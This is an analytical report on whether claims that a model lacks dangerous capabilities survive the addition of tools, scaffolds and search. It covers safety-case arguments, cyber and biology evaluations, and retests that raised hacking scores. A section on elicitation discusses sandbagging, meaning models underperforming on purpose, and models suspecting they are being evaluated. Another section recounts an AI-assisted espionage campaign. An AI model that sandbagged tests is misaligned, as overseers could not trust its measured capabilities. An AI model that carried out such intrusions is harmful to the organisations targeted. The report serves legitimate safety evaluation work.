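# When a model becomes an agent: do claims that it lacks a dangerous capability still hold?

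## What an inability claim says and what it rests on

An inability claim is the claim that an AI model cannot do a specified dangerous thing, even if nothing restrains it. Examples include helping a layperson make a biological weapon, breaking into a power company's network, and copying itself onto servers outside its developer's control. Companies that train large language models test for such abilities before release, and when a model fails the tests, they often cite this as a reason to think it is safe to release.

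An inability claim becomes an attestation when someone signs a statement that a named party tested a named model and found a stated result. A customer or regulator may keep the attestation on file for months while other people build systems the testers never saw, for example by connecting the model to a search engine or writing a program that keeps it working for hours. Whether the attestation covers those systems depends on what the testers did and how they concluded from the model's failures on some tests that it "cannot" do something.

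### From base model to agent

In this report, a base model is the model as its developer releases it, before anyone adds tools or a scaffold. Machine-learning researchers often use the term more narrowly, for a model that has not yet been fine-tuned (trained further on examples of wanted behaviour). On its own, a base model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word.

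A simple office task is to find out which account had the most failed logins in March from a folder of 400 web server log files. In a chat window, the base model has no access to the folder, so it can only guess or give a good explanation of how to find the answer.

To get the answer from the model, an engineer adds a tool and a scaffold. A tool is something outside the model that it can call, such as a code interpreter, a search engine or specialist software. The tool here is a shell, the text window through which programmers give a computer commands. A scaffold, also called a harness, is the program around the model that runs it in a loop, passes it tool results, manages its memory and controls when it stops.

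The scaffold first sends the model the question, a description of the shell and a format for commands. The model outputs a command that lists the folder. The scaffold picks the command out of the text, runs it, adds the list of files to the transcript and sends the whole transcript back. The model then outputs a command that searches every file for failed logins, but the shell returns an error because half of the files are compressed. The next command unpacks them. The search then returns 9,000 lines, far more than the engineer wanted to pass on, so the scaffold cuts them to 200 and notes the cut. The model next writes a short script that counts the lines for each account. The script prints a table, the model outputs the top name in the final-answer format, and the scaffold ends the loop.

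An agent is a model together with its scaffold and tools, working through a task in several steps. The model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, were the same in the chat that could not answer and the agent that could. The outcome depended heavily on the engineer's choices, such as whether an error goes back to the model or ends the run, how much of a long output to pass on, and how many answers to accept. The engineer also set the token budget, which is the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt at a task. In the simplest designs the model re-reads the whole transcript at every step, so long tasks use up the budget quickly. If this run had reached its limit at the compressed files, the log would show a failure, but we would learn almost nothing from it about the model's skill.

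### Proxy tasks and elicitation

Testers can't safely let people build a bioweapon to find out whether a model helps them do it, so they use a proxy task, which is safe and can be graded. If the model fails the proxy task, they take this as evidence that it lacks the dangerous capability. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) suggests proxies for three threats. For a terrorist who asks a chatbot for a weapons cookbook, the proxy is a set of questions related to bioweapon development, with a threshold of 50% correct. For AI systems that earn money and copy themselves across the internet, it is using a browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. For the theft of another AI system's weights from a laboratory's servers, it is spotting weaknesses in authentication when given a list of relevant information.

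Each of these proxies is designed for a particular set of tools and would measure something different with other tools. The quiz is designed for a model with no tools, and the marketplace task for one with a browser. In the authentication task, the testers supply information that a real intruder would have to find.

When a developer attests that a model lacks a dangerous capability, it usually means that the model stays below a capability threshold, the level of that capability at which a framework or law requires stronger safeguards. It is harder to show that a model is below a threshold than above it. Clymer and colleagues point out that a developer can easily show that a system has a dangerous capability by demonstrating it. A failed test, however, may mean either that the model cannot do the task or that the testers did not get it to. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show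 its best performance on a test, through prompts, tools, scaffolds, fine-tuning or more computation. When elicitation falls short, the test result understates what the model can do, which is called under-elicitation.

Refusals are a plain case. A model that declines to plan a propaganda campaign has not shown that it would plan one badly. For its test of simulated influence operations, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 therefore reports the score of a "helpful-only" variant, a version of the model with reduced safety training. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's tests at release.)

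### The six premises of the argument

The same work by Clymer and colleagues gives the fullest statement of the inability argument. It discusses safety cases, which are structured rationales that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a given setting, and sorts the arguments for them into four kinds. An inability argument holds that the system could not cause a catastrophe at all. A control argument holds that measures around the system, such as monitoring, prevent it from doing so. The third kind holds that the system would not cause a catastrophe although it could. The fourth, for very advanced systems, holds that credible AI advisers vouch for the system.

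They set a high bar for inability. The system must be unable to cause the harm in any realistic setting, including on an unmonitored server with a great deal of computing power, and even if the developer published the weights and removed every restriction. Those settings clearly include use by an agent builder (whoever joins a model to a scaffold and tools) with a better scaffold and a bigger budget. An inability claim in their sense therefore already covers the agents that people will make from the model, though the evidence for the claim may not cover them.

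The argument has six premises. Clymer and colleagues discuss scaffolds only under the last, but a new tool or scaffold can also undermine earlier premises.

| Premise | Can a new tool or scaffold defeat it? |
|---|---|
| A red team (testers who play the attacker) has identified the strategies by which users or the AI system could cause the harm. | Yes. A tool can open a route that nobody listed. |
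| If the model fails the proxy tasks, it cannot carry out those strategies. | Yes. The tool may perform the very step that the proxy tested. |
| The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them. | The old result stands as a record, but the agent may pass the same test. |
| Fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability to do the proxy tasks. | In part. A scaffold may lead the model to a method that the training examples lacked. |
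| The model stays unable as it learns, or as people modify it, while it is in use. | Yes, if additions around the model count as modifications. |
| The red team is about as good as real users, and the AI system itself, at finding harmful strategies. | Yes, and most directly. |

In an old attestation, the link between the proxy and the danger deserves the most suspicion. Suppose a model scores 40% on the weapons quiz from memory. With a search engine it might score much higher, and the old failure, though genuine, would no longer indicate what a terrorist could get out of the system. But if the proxy tests a kind of judgment that no available tool supplies, adding a tool does not change the inference. The effect depends on the particular task and the particular tool.

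Fine-tuning is important to the argument because it addresses the worry that the model is hiding a capability. The red team records itself performing the proxy tasks and trains the model on the recordings (supervised fine-tuning). If the model still fails, Clymer and colleagues regard that as strong evidence of inability, at least by the recorded methods. They list four ways this inference could be wrong: the model might succeed by a method missing from the recordings, the training might not converge, the examples might be too few or too similar, or a sufficiently advanced system might resist the training. Failure after reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts, is weaker evidence because the method does not directly encourage intelligent exploration. They also think researchers do not yet understand the assumptions behind supervised fine-tuning well. For agents,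 missing methods are the most important of the four problems, because recordings made with a bare shell don't show how to use a protein-design program or a vulnerability scanner.

When Clymer and colleagues discuss continued inability, they have in mind changes to the model itself. A system that kept learning from hundreds of conversations with biology professors might infer a step it was missing, and anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. A scaffold doesn't change the weights, so a developer could claim that continued inability still holds after somebody has built a powerful agent from the model. On a narrow reading, the developer would be right. But that reading is of little use to the holder of an attestation, because the harm comes from the system in use, scaffold included.

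An inability claim also rests on the competence of the red team. Clymer and colleagues expect that testers will not find the best scaffold for any given task. They cite chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its intermediate steps before answering, as a past discovery that substantially raised effective capabilities. They suggest two ways for developers to deal with this. Developers can monitor scaffolds as they improve and take the model out of service if it becomes dangerous, which requires that the weights be secure. Or they can establish a margin of safety by testing the model on easier versions of the task and showing that it falls well short of the dangerous version. For example, if the model gets no further than the second in a series of increasingly hard tasks that ends in an autonomous cyberattack, the remaining tasks are the margin. Clymer and colleagues think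 GPT-2, a model from 2019, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they find it hard to rule out that later modifications such as better scaffolds will make AI systems dangerous, so they ask for a large margin. They also expect that inability arguments will eventually stop working, since a system able to automate half of cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one answer to how large a margin an inability claim needs. Its hypothetical developer leaves a buffer for one year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, and another for additional training with over 10% of the computation used in the original training. When improvements have used up the buffer, the developer must write a new safety case. This is only an illustration, and Buhl and colleagues don't claim that such a case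 would suffice. Many attestations would benefit from an expiry condition like this one, which depends on how scaffolds have changed since the attestation was made. The weakness is the forecast, because a year of average progress is a poor guide to how much the model gains when somebody connects it to the one program that does the hard part.

### How testers argue that they tried hard enough

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, turns the general argument into a template that a developer could fill in for cyberattacks. It breaks the top claim (no unacceptable cyber risk) into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it. In the worked example, the danger is that the model could help a technical non-expert find or exploit vulnerabilities in critical national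 infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice can. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must find a hidden string of characters in a target system. The passing mark depends on how well people at each level do without the model.

The template addresses agents in its last part, which leads from the proxy tasks to the evaluation. The developer must first choose the evaluation setups and justify the choice with expert input. People might work through the tasks with the model in a chat window, which shows how much it lowers the skill an attacker needs. Or the model might run as an agent, alone or with hints from an evaluator. Goemans and colleagues want the agent tested separately because a threat actor with technical skills could build one, for instance with the public toolkit LangChain, and that agent could be more capable than the same person using the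 model through chat. By this standard, a developer's case is incomplete if it ran only a chat study and the threats include someone who could build such an agent.

The argument next gives the result itself and claims that the model was not under-elicited. Goemans and colleagues split under-elicitation into two kinds. "Prosaic" under-elicitation means that the evaluators did not work hard enough, and sandbagging means that the model underperforms on purpose. They acknowledge that the template assumes these are the only two kinds and provides no evidence for this.

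They argue that how much effort evaluators should put into elicitation depends on the attacker. Limited elicitation may be enough for an unsophisticated attacker, while a sophisticated one calls for more, up to state-of-the-art elicitation, which includes better prompts, tools such as a web browser, agent scaffolds and fine-tuning on specialised data. The evaluators revise all of these over several rounds on a set of practice tasks, until they see no more spurious failures and further gains are small. They keep a record of the process, and an independent reviewer reads it together with the transcripts of individual runs.

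The allowance for unsophisticated attackers looks too generous. It assumes that a person with little skill will use the model in a simple way, which holds only as long as good scaffolds take skill to obtain. If anyone can download a toolkit, a novice can benefit from somebody else's engineering. For a claim about agents, the ready-made tools available to attackers are therefore a better measure of the elicitation required than the attackers' own skill.

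Goemans and colleagues suggest that evaluators keep up with new scaffolds by continuously monitoring public agent leaderboards (GAIA, AgentBench, SWE-bench, MLE-bench and Cybench), code repositories and preprints. If a new scaffold raises the scores of agents built on similar models, the evaluators learn that their own setup has fallen behind. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that this visibility is always imperfect and that some actors have reasons not to disclose their improvements. A criminal group with a better scaffold will not enter it in a public ranking, and a company that sells agents may prefer to keep its methods private. Of the five leaderboards, only Cybench is about security and none is about biology, so they provide only indirect evidence of what agents can do in a laboratory.

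Fine-tuning has a similar gap, because a nation state may own a private collection of software vulnerabilities, and training on it could elicit more capability from the model than the evaluators' public examples did. The template's remedy for both kinds of secrecy is to set the capability threshold conservatively, so that an unseen improvement does not make the model dangerous. More diligent testing cannot replace this margin of safety, because the margin guards against improvements the testers could not find.

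The template's treatment of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, is dated. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought current models were very unlikely to be capable of it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the two models that Anthropic released in November 2026 expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Recognising a test does not mean that a model has failed it on purpose, but anyone writing a new attestation can hardly dismiss that possibility based on a judgment about 2024 models.

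### Strong and weak claims

Inability claims with similar wording can rest on very different tests. A claim is weak if the model was tested only in a chat window or with a minimal scaffold, such as a bare loop and a shell. It is strong if evaluators used the best tools and scaffolds known at the time and kept working on them until they stopped finding improvements.

Let *p*(*h*) be the model's success rate at a task in setup *h*, where *h* covers the tools, the scaffold and the budget. The claim that the model cannot do the task, whatever people build around it, is a claim about the largest value of *p*(*h*) over all the setups that somebody might realistically use. A test in one setup *h*₀ measures *p*(*h*₀), which is at most that largest value. A weak test therefore gives only a lower bound on what agents made from this model can do, while the claim needs an upper bound. A strong test does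 not give a true upper bound either, but its *h*₀ comes from a deliberate search for the highest value. If the best setup that experts could find fails by a wide margin, an ordinary agent builder's setup will probably fail too.

A strong test may overstate the danger, since few users will ever match the evaluators' efforts. That matters for most purposes, but for an inability claim the error is on the safe side, and failure on a strong test is stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability. A better objection is that the test uses only the best methods known at the time. A claim that was strong in January may be only moderately strong by December, even if the model hasn't changed, because better methods may have been found.

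Anyone holding an inability claim should also check that the test report behind it attests to inability. METR (2026), an independent evaluation organisation, tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release to find out whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research and development. It used five tasks and had API access (a connection through which programs send requests to the model) over ten business days. METR states that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. The report is useful evidence, but it is not independent proof that the model is below the threshold.

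In an invented example of an ordinary attestation, a developer attests that its model cannot break into a certain practice network and read a protected file there. The evidence is 0 successes in 50 independent runs, with nothing carried over between them. In each run the model had a shell, 2 million tokens and one submission. Months later, an agent builder connects the same model to a search engine and a vulnerability scanner, puts it in a scaffold that keeps notes and checks its own work, raises the token budget and allows several submissions. The builder's customer asks whether the attestation still holds.

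The attestation is better than many because it gives the number of runs, the tool, the budget and the number of submissions, though zero successes in 50 runs is compatible with a success rate slightly above zero. But the developer doesn't say which scaffold it used, whether it tried others, whether it fine-tuned the model on the task or whether it removed the model's refusals. It also doesn't say how the runs failed. The model may never have found a way into the network, or it may have got in, found the right machine and then run out of tokens in thirty of the runs. Either would give 0 out of 50, but the wide margin of safety in the first case would be nearly gone in the second. Until the developer supplies the missing facts, the customer has to treat this as a weak claim.

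### Where developers still claim inability in late 2026

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers relied largely on inability arguments, whether explicitly or implicitly. This is no longer true of all the most capable models. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for capabilities related to making non-novel weapons and CB-2 for those related to novel ones. In its 22 September 2026 card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities and relies on safeguards at that level.

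Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the company's top models as two versions of one underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. This arrangement would have little point if the model lacked dangerous abilities in those fields. In Anthropic's own test on 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, as Help Net Security reports, while classifiers on Fable block tasks such as penetration testing and writing exploits. OpenAI also limits access, offering GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing. Clymer and colleagues call arguments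 that rest on such measures control arguments. Somebody who builds an agent on Fable has to ask whether the safeguards still work inside the agent, and an old inability result doesn't answer that question.

Anthropic also makes inability claims about higher capability levels. It judges that Opus 5.5 does not have CB-2 capabilities because the model differs only modestly from the earlier Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in that model. It also considers Opus 5.5 far from substituting for its research scientists and engineers. Its claim about cyberattacks is more guarded, saying that it sees "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities". This means that testers found no sign of the ability, and the strength of this evidence depends on how thoroughly they tried to elicit it.

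The card for Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, keeps the CB-2 verdict. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes the account of the exercise behind it, in which teams of specialists worked with the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found the model poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. The verdict seems reasonable on these numbers, and thezvi agrees with it, but he complains that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what number would have changed it. He rejects the card's verdict on whether the model speeds up Anthropic's own research, citing an estimate by METR that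 AI was speeding up that research by a factor of about 1.9.

The teams reported significant operational issues, which Anthropic attributes at least partly to particular product surfaces and tool use, and not necessarily to the model's capability. This matters more for agents than the scores do because, if Anthropic is right, a better scaffold might remove some of the shortfall without any change to the model. The poor judgment about novelty looks more like a property of the model itself. An attestation that reported these two sources of failure separately would be far more useful to the next agent builder than one that reported only the total.

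Developers also assess smaller models by comparing them with larger ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published on 30 June, notes that the model does not advance the company's capability frontier compared with its more capable Opus and Mythos models. If a more capable model stayed below a threshold under thorough testing, the smaller model very likely does too. This inference takes little work and is mostly sound, but it depends on how well the larger model's capabilities were elicited. It also doesn't help with a level like CB-1 that the larger model may already have reached, so the smaller model needs its own tests for that level.

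Who holds the weights also matters. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight new models from four companies between 9 and 18 November, all available only through the vendors' own or partners' services. If a new scaffold made one of these models dangerous, its vendor could still restrict or withdraw it, the fallback that Clymer and colleagues describe. A developer that publishes the weights of a small model has no such fallback, so its inability claim must account from the start for every scaffold people write later.

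## What code execution, search and specialist tools add

Two models can score zero on the same hacking test for different reasons. One may have found a workable approach but had no way to run a program, while the other couldn't work out what to run. Access to a shell may be enough for the first model to succeed, but the second will probably fail again. Whether a claim that a model lacks a capability still holds after it gets a new tool therefore depends on why the model failed and what the tool does.

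### Four ways a tool can help

A tool can let the model act. In the log-file example, the base model could explain how to count failed logins but could not open the folder. A shell removes that kind of failure, but it doesn't help a model that doesn't know which command to issue or that loses track of the goal after thirty commands.

Tools such as search engines and databases can also supply information the model lacks, such as details of a software flaw that became public after its training ended. They can't supply knowledge that nobody has written down, which is common in laboratory work, and the model may still draw the wrong conclusion from what it reads.

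Compilers, debuggers and test programs return feedback on an attempt, which lets the model repair a near miss. Without feedback, the model has to be right the first time, and an answer with one misplaced character fails just as a hopeless one does. Feedback is of little use when the first attempt is far from correct or when the model misreads the error message. It also has to be quick and cheap. Running a program shows within a second whether it crashes, whereas a failed cell culture can take days to show and may give no hint of the cause.

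A tool can do a step that the model does badly. Language models make mistakes in long calculations that a Python interpreter does not, and specialist software can take over much larger pieces of work. The model still has to choose the tool, give it sensible inputs and recognise a bad result.

Most tools help in several of these ways at once. A Python interpreter, for example, runs code, reports errors and does arithmetic, so a retest rarely shows which of these changed the result.

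### Meta's test and Google's retest

In April 2024, Meta published *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests for language models. Some of the tests measured whether a model could exploit flaws in software. For most of these, a generator produced programs of about 100 lines, each with a planted flaw, and the model had to supply an input that triggered it. Every program came with a working solution, which the model never saw, so the testers knew that each task was solvable. Because the programs were new, a model could not have memorised the answers.

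One kind of test involved buffer overflows, in which a program copies input into a stretch of memory that is too short for it and the excess overwrites neighbouring data. A model earned 0.5 for changing the neighbouring value and 1.0 for changing it to a value within a set range. The other kind of test covered more types of memory error and scored 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Most models scored 0 on the buffer overflows and on a further set of database attacks, where GPT-4 scored 20%. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states". They also noticed that models with better general coding ability scored higher, and expected models to get better at exploiting flaws as their coding improved.

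Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024) reran two of Meta's test types. They work at Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown software flaws, and they thought Meta had made the task unrealistically hard. The model received the whole source file and had to reply with a single string that would break the program, without writing out any reasoning. Human researchers form a guess, try it and revise it, which Meta's prompt did not allow.

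Their system, Project Naptime, gave the model a code browser to navigate the source code, a Python interpreter to do calculations and build precise inputs, and a debugger to run the program and inspect its state. A fourth tool let the model report success, and the system then automatically checked whether the attack had worked. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps. Glazunov and Brand tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, and added two Google Gemini models that Meta had not tested. They also repeated Meta's original prompt, which gave results for the same models with and without the tools.

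| Test and model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow: GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Buffer overflow: GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Buffer overflow: Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Memory corruption: GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
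| Memory corruption: GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Memory corruption: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Memory corruption: Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

Glazunov and Brand's headline figures are larger than some of these. They report that the top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on buffer overflows and from 0.24 to 0.76 on memory corruption. The 0.24 was another model's score. GPT-4 Turbo, which reached 0.76, had scored 0.16 in Meta's paper. Part of its rise came from a change to the test. Glazunov and Brand compiled the programs with AddressSanitizer, which makes memory errors crash a program reliably, and this alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.16 to 0.32 on a single attempt with Meta's prompt. They then found that some of the programs contained an unintended, easy crash. After they removed it and reran the tests, GPT-4 Turbo's best score was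 0.55. The memory-corruption rows in the table come from this corrected version, with AddressSanitizer in both setups.

Repeated attempts contributed more to the gain on some tests than on others. On buffer overflows, 20 attempts with Meta's prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.02 to 0.20, and every success earned only half a mark, for an answer of roughly the right length. A single attempt in Naptime scored 0.71. On memory corruption, neither tools nor repeated attempts did much alone, so a tester who tried only one of them would have reported almost no change. GPT-4 Turbo rose from 0.26 to 0.32 with either 20 attempts without tools or a single attempt with them, and to 0.55 with both. Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with tools on a single attempt, but did best of all the models when it had tools and 20 attempts.

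GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly gained from Naptime on buffer overflows, scoring 0.21 against 0.19 at 20 attempts. To use Naptime well, a model has to request the source code, write valid Python, run the target and report the result, and Glazunov and Brand found that smaller models could not reliably do all of this in one attempt. The prompt also held the smaller models back because, like Meta's, it did not mention that there was a flaw to exploit. When the researchers added one sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72, which shows that the instructions had caused most of its apparent inability.

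The retest does not isolate the effect of the tools. Naptime also let the models reason in writing, which would probably have raised the scores a little without any tool. The code browser can't have contributed much, because Meta's prompt already contained the whole program, and Glazunov and Brand call the browser excessive for tasks this small. The gain must have come mostly from reasoning, calculation and feedback, but the scores don't measure how much each contributed.

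Meta's scores were accurate for a model that had to answer in one string. Its wider conclusion about attack and defence may well have been right for 2024 too, but after June the scores no longer supported it. Glazunov and Brand cautioned that these tests always contain a flaw to find, whereas much of real security research is working out where to look. They thought such agents needed to improve substantially before they would matter in a researcher's daily work. That November, Willison (2024) reported that Project Zero had used Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, to find a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a database program. Big Sleep ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had scored 0.01 on buffer overflows with Meta's prompt.

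### When a shell is not enough

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) found that a test that gives the model a shell and a good prompt can still miss most of what an agent can do. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, built 40 emulated company networks of 22 to 50 machines. A system succeeded on a network if it reached at least one critical asset, such as a protected data file, in any of five attempts.

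In the plain setup, the model wrote its own shell commands, guided by a prompt that the researchers had prepared with a security expert. In Incalmo, the model plans using five high-level actions, and conventional programs turn each action into commands. Other services record what the system has learned about the network, so the model can look it up when needed.

With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the plain setup succeeded on 3 of the 40 networks and Incalmo on 37. Incalmo succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks, but it obtained every critical asset on only 9. It sometimes missed the rest because the model stopped after obtaining the first one.

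Singer and colleagues then tested which parts of Incalmo mattered, using ten models and ten of the networks. When they replaced the five high-level actions with 19 low-level ones, no model succeeded on any network. When they kept the actions but removed the model's access to the records, it still succeeded on some networks, but on one to five fewer than with the full system. Incalmo also mattered more than model size. Small models with Incalmo succeeded on 9 of the 10 networks, while larger models with a plain shell succeeded on 2.

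The commands in the logs help to explain this. Depending on the model and network, between 47% and 90% of the shell agent's commands were irrelevant to the goal. It used incorrect commands for 6% to 41% of the relevant tasks, and one such mistake early in a chain can hide everything that should follow. A short menu of actions guards against irrelevant commands, and using conventional programs to carry out the actions avoids mistyped ones. In a further test on three networks, the researchers let Claude Sonnet 3.5 carry out all five actions itself, and it never succeeded. When it carried out only one of the actions, it could succeed on all three networks, depending on which action it was. The model could therefore plan the attack but not carry out every step itself.

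Incalmo failed on three networks for a different reason. They required scans from both outside and inside, and the planning model did not seem to grasp that a network looks different depending on where it is scanned from. None of its tools supplied that understanding. All 40 networks lacked defenders and contained only known vulnerabilities, so 37 out of 40 is not an estimate of its success rate against a real company. The results also do not cover OpenAI's reasoning models or GPT-5, because a safeguard in OpenAI's public interface blocked the attacks.

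Later models depend less on such a layer. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had succeeded on a minority of simulated networks of this kind with only a shell and standard open-source tools, while earlier Anthropic models had needed a custom toolkit. A measurement of how much a tool helps therefore applies only to the model tested. The next model may be able to do the same step without the tool, in which case the lack of the tool is no longer reassuring.

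Real attackers have also built such systems. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had built their own framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's released coding agent, and connected it largely to ordinary security-testing software. They targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them, and Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Goemans and colleagues had anticipated this type of attacker a year earlier, when they asked developers to test for people who build their own agents. But a developer cannot foresee the particular design, so a test of the model in its ordinary product would not have covered this framework. The case does not show how much the framework added, because nobody ran the same attacks without it. The 80% to 90% figure measures the AI's share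 of the work, which could be high even if skilled people would have broken into the same organisations by hand.

### Search and published answers

A model with a search engine may look up the answers to a test instead of working them out. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) gives the clearest account of this problem. Deep research is an agent that OpenAI built on an early version of its o3 model. It can browse the web, read files the user provides and run Python in a sandbox without internet access.

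OpenAI tested the agent on more than 100 public capture-the-flag challenges, with and without browsing. Given 12 attempts at each challenge and no browsing, it solved 82% of those at high-school level, 55% at college level and 47% at professional level. With browsing, it solved 92%, 91% and 70%. On these figures alone, browsing seems to add a lot to the model's hacking skill.

OpenAI then read the transcripts and found that in many runs the agent had come across published solutions to the same challenge, sometimes including the flag. When it removed the runs in which the agent had found hints or solutions, the single-attempt success rate with browsing fell from 56.8% to 39% at college level and from 29.6% to 17.7% at professional level, but only from 62.9% to 59.1% at high-school level. The remaining success rates were within the margin of error of those without browsing, so OpenAI concluded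 that the gain came mainly from published answers.

That is a reasonable conclusion about skill, although the comparison is a little rough because the challenges with good write-ups online may differ in difficulty from the rest. A more serious problem is that whether runs with published answers should count depends on the inability claim. They should not count if the claim is about attacks on new systems. They should count if it is about a known flaw with a published attack method, because a real attacker's agent can look the method up too, and excluding those runs hides a real increase in danger.

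Browsing made little difference on most of the other tests in the card. OpenAI asked the agent 108 questions about what had gone wrong in faulty laboratory protocols and how to fix it. The released version scored 28% with browsing and 27% without, compared with a median of 42% for scientists with PhDs. Browsing added 3 points on a published test of hazardous biological knowledge and 4 points on an unpublished test of practical know-how. With or without browsing, the agent fixed 68% of the software bugs in a well-known benchmark and won at least a bronze medal in 11% of a set of machine-learning competitions.

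The card doesn't establish what limited the model in these cases, but the tests suggest possible reasons. Many of the practical questions are about details known only to people who have tried the protocol, and search can't find those details if nobody has posted them. In the protocol questions, the hard part is probably diagnosing the problem, since the protocols are common and published. Repairing software and training models depend mainly on writing code and seeing whether it works, and the agent already had tools for that.

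Browsing did help on a set of 350 unpublished virology questions, where the released version with browsing scored 55%. OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model finding useful information online, though not the answers. A developer who has measured the effect of search on one biology test therefore can't assume the same effect on another.

### Why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology

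A few months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) described a product that combines deep research's web research with a remote visual browser from an earlier agent called Operator, a terminal with limited network access, and connectors to outside data such as a user's Google Drive.

OpenAI treated this launch as High capability in biology and chemistry and turned on the safeguards for that level. A model meets the High threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and called the decision precautionary. In February it had rated deep research only Medium, because deep research could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat, though several of OpenAI's tests suggested that its models were on the cusp of helping novices. By July, OpenAI was no longer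 willing to rely on an inability claim, although it hadn't shown that the claim was false.

The tools may have contributed to this, but how much is unknown. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that the agent answered 4 out of 10 questions correctly on a test called World-Class Biology, compared with 1.5 for o3. The agent combined a new model with new tools, so the difference can't be credited to the tools alone. OpenAI later made the same decision for gpt-5-thinking, which suggests that its models' general ability had risen close to the threshold.

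The July card also shows how an old result can stop describing the system in use. When OpenAI compared the agent with o3 on factual questions, o3 scored higher than it had in its own system card. The earlier tests had run without browsing, and OpenAI thought it fairer to compare the agent with a version of o3 that could browse. These tests measured accuracy rather than danger, but relying on results obtained without browsing could lead a reader to underestimate a dangerous capability in the same way. When both could browse, the agent's additional tools brought no gain. The agent scored 91.4% on one of the question sets and o3 scored 95.4%, a gap that OpenAI attributes partly to flaws in the grading.

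In both cards, OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound and says that different scaffolding, longer runs and more fine-tuning, among other things, could bring out more capability. An agent builder who adds tools is therefore going beyond what OpenAI claims to have measured.

### Biological design software

Specialist software in biology could matter more than search, because it does work that a language model could hardly do in text. Protein-design programs, for example, propose new sequences and predict how they will fold. There are few public measurements of models that operate such software, and they are recent. Most of those described here come from SecureBio, an independent evaluator. SecureBio also ran external biology tests of OpenAI's agent, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*.

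SecureBio's ABLE test has an agent work through a protein-design workflow, from retrieving a structure to generating sequences and checking the designs. In April 2026, SecureBio ran it on an unreleased model and described the performance as strong but less conclusive than on its knowledge tests, where the model had beaten all the human experts. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers a model that OpenAI released to a limited group in June 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol did as well as or better than any other model on every ABLE task it attempted, but it refused the highest-level planning steps, so the results don't show how well it could plan a design project without those refusals.

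In another SecureBio test, an agent has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper describing it. GPT-5.6 Sol's versions reached an average of 82% of the original tools' published performance. The specialists who worked with the model by hand were impressed by its abilities as an agent, but they still had to supply judgment and perspective that it lacked and that design software is unlikely to provide.

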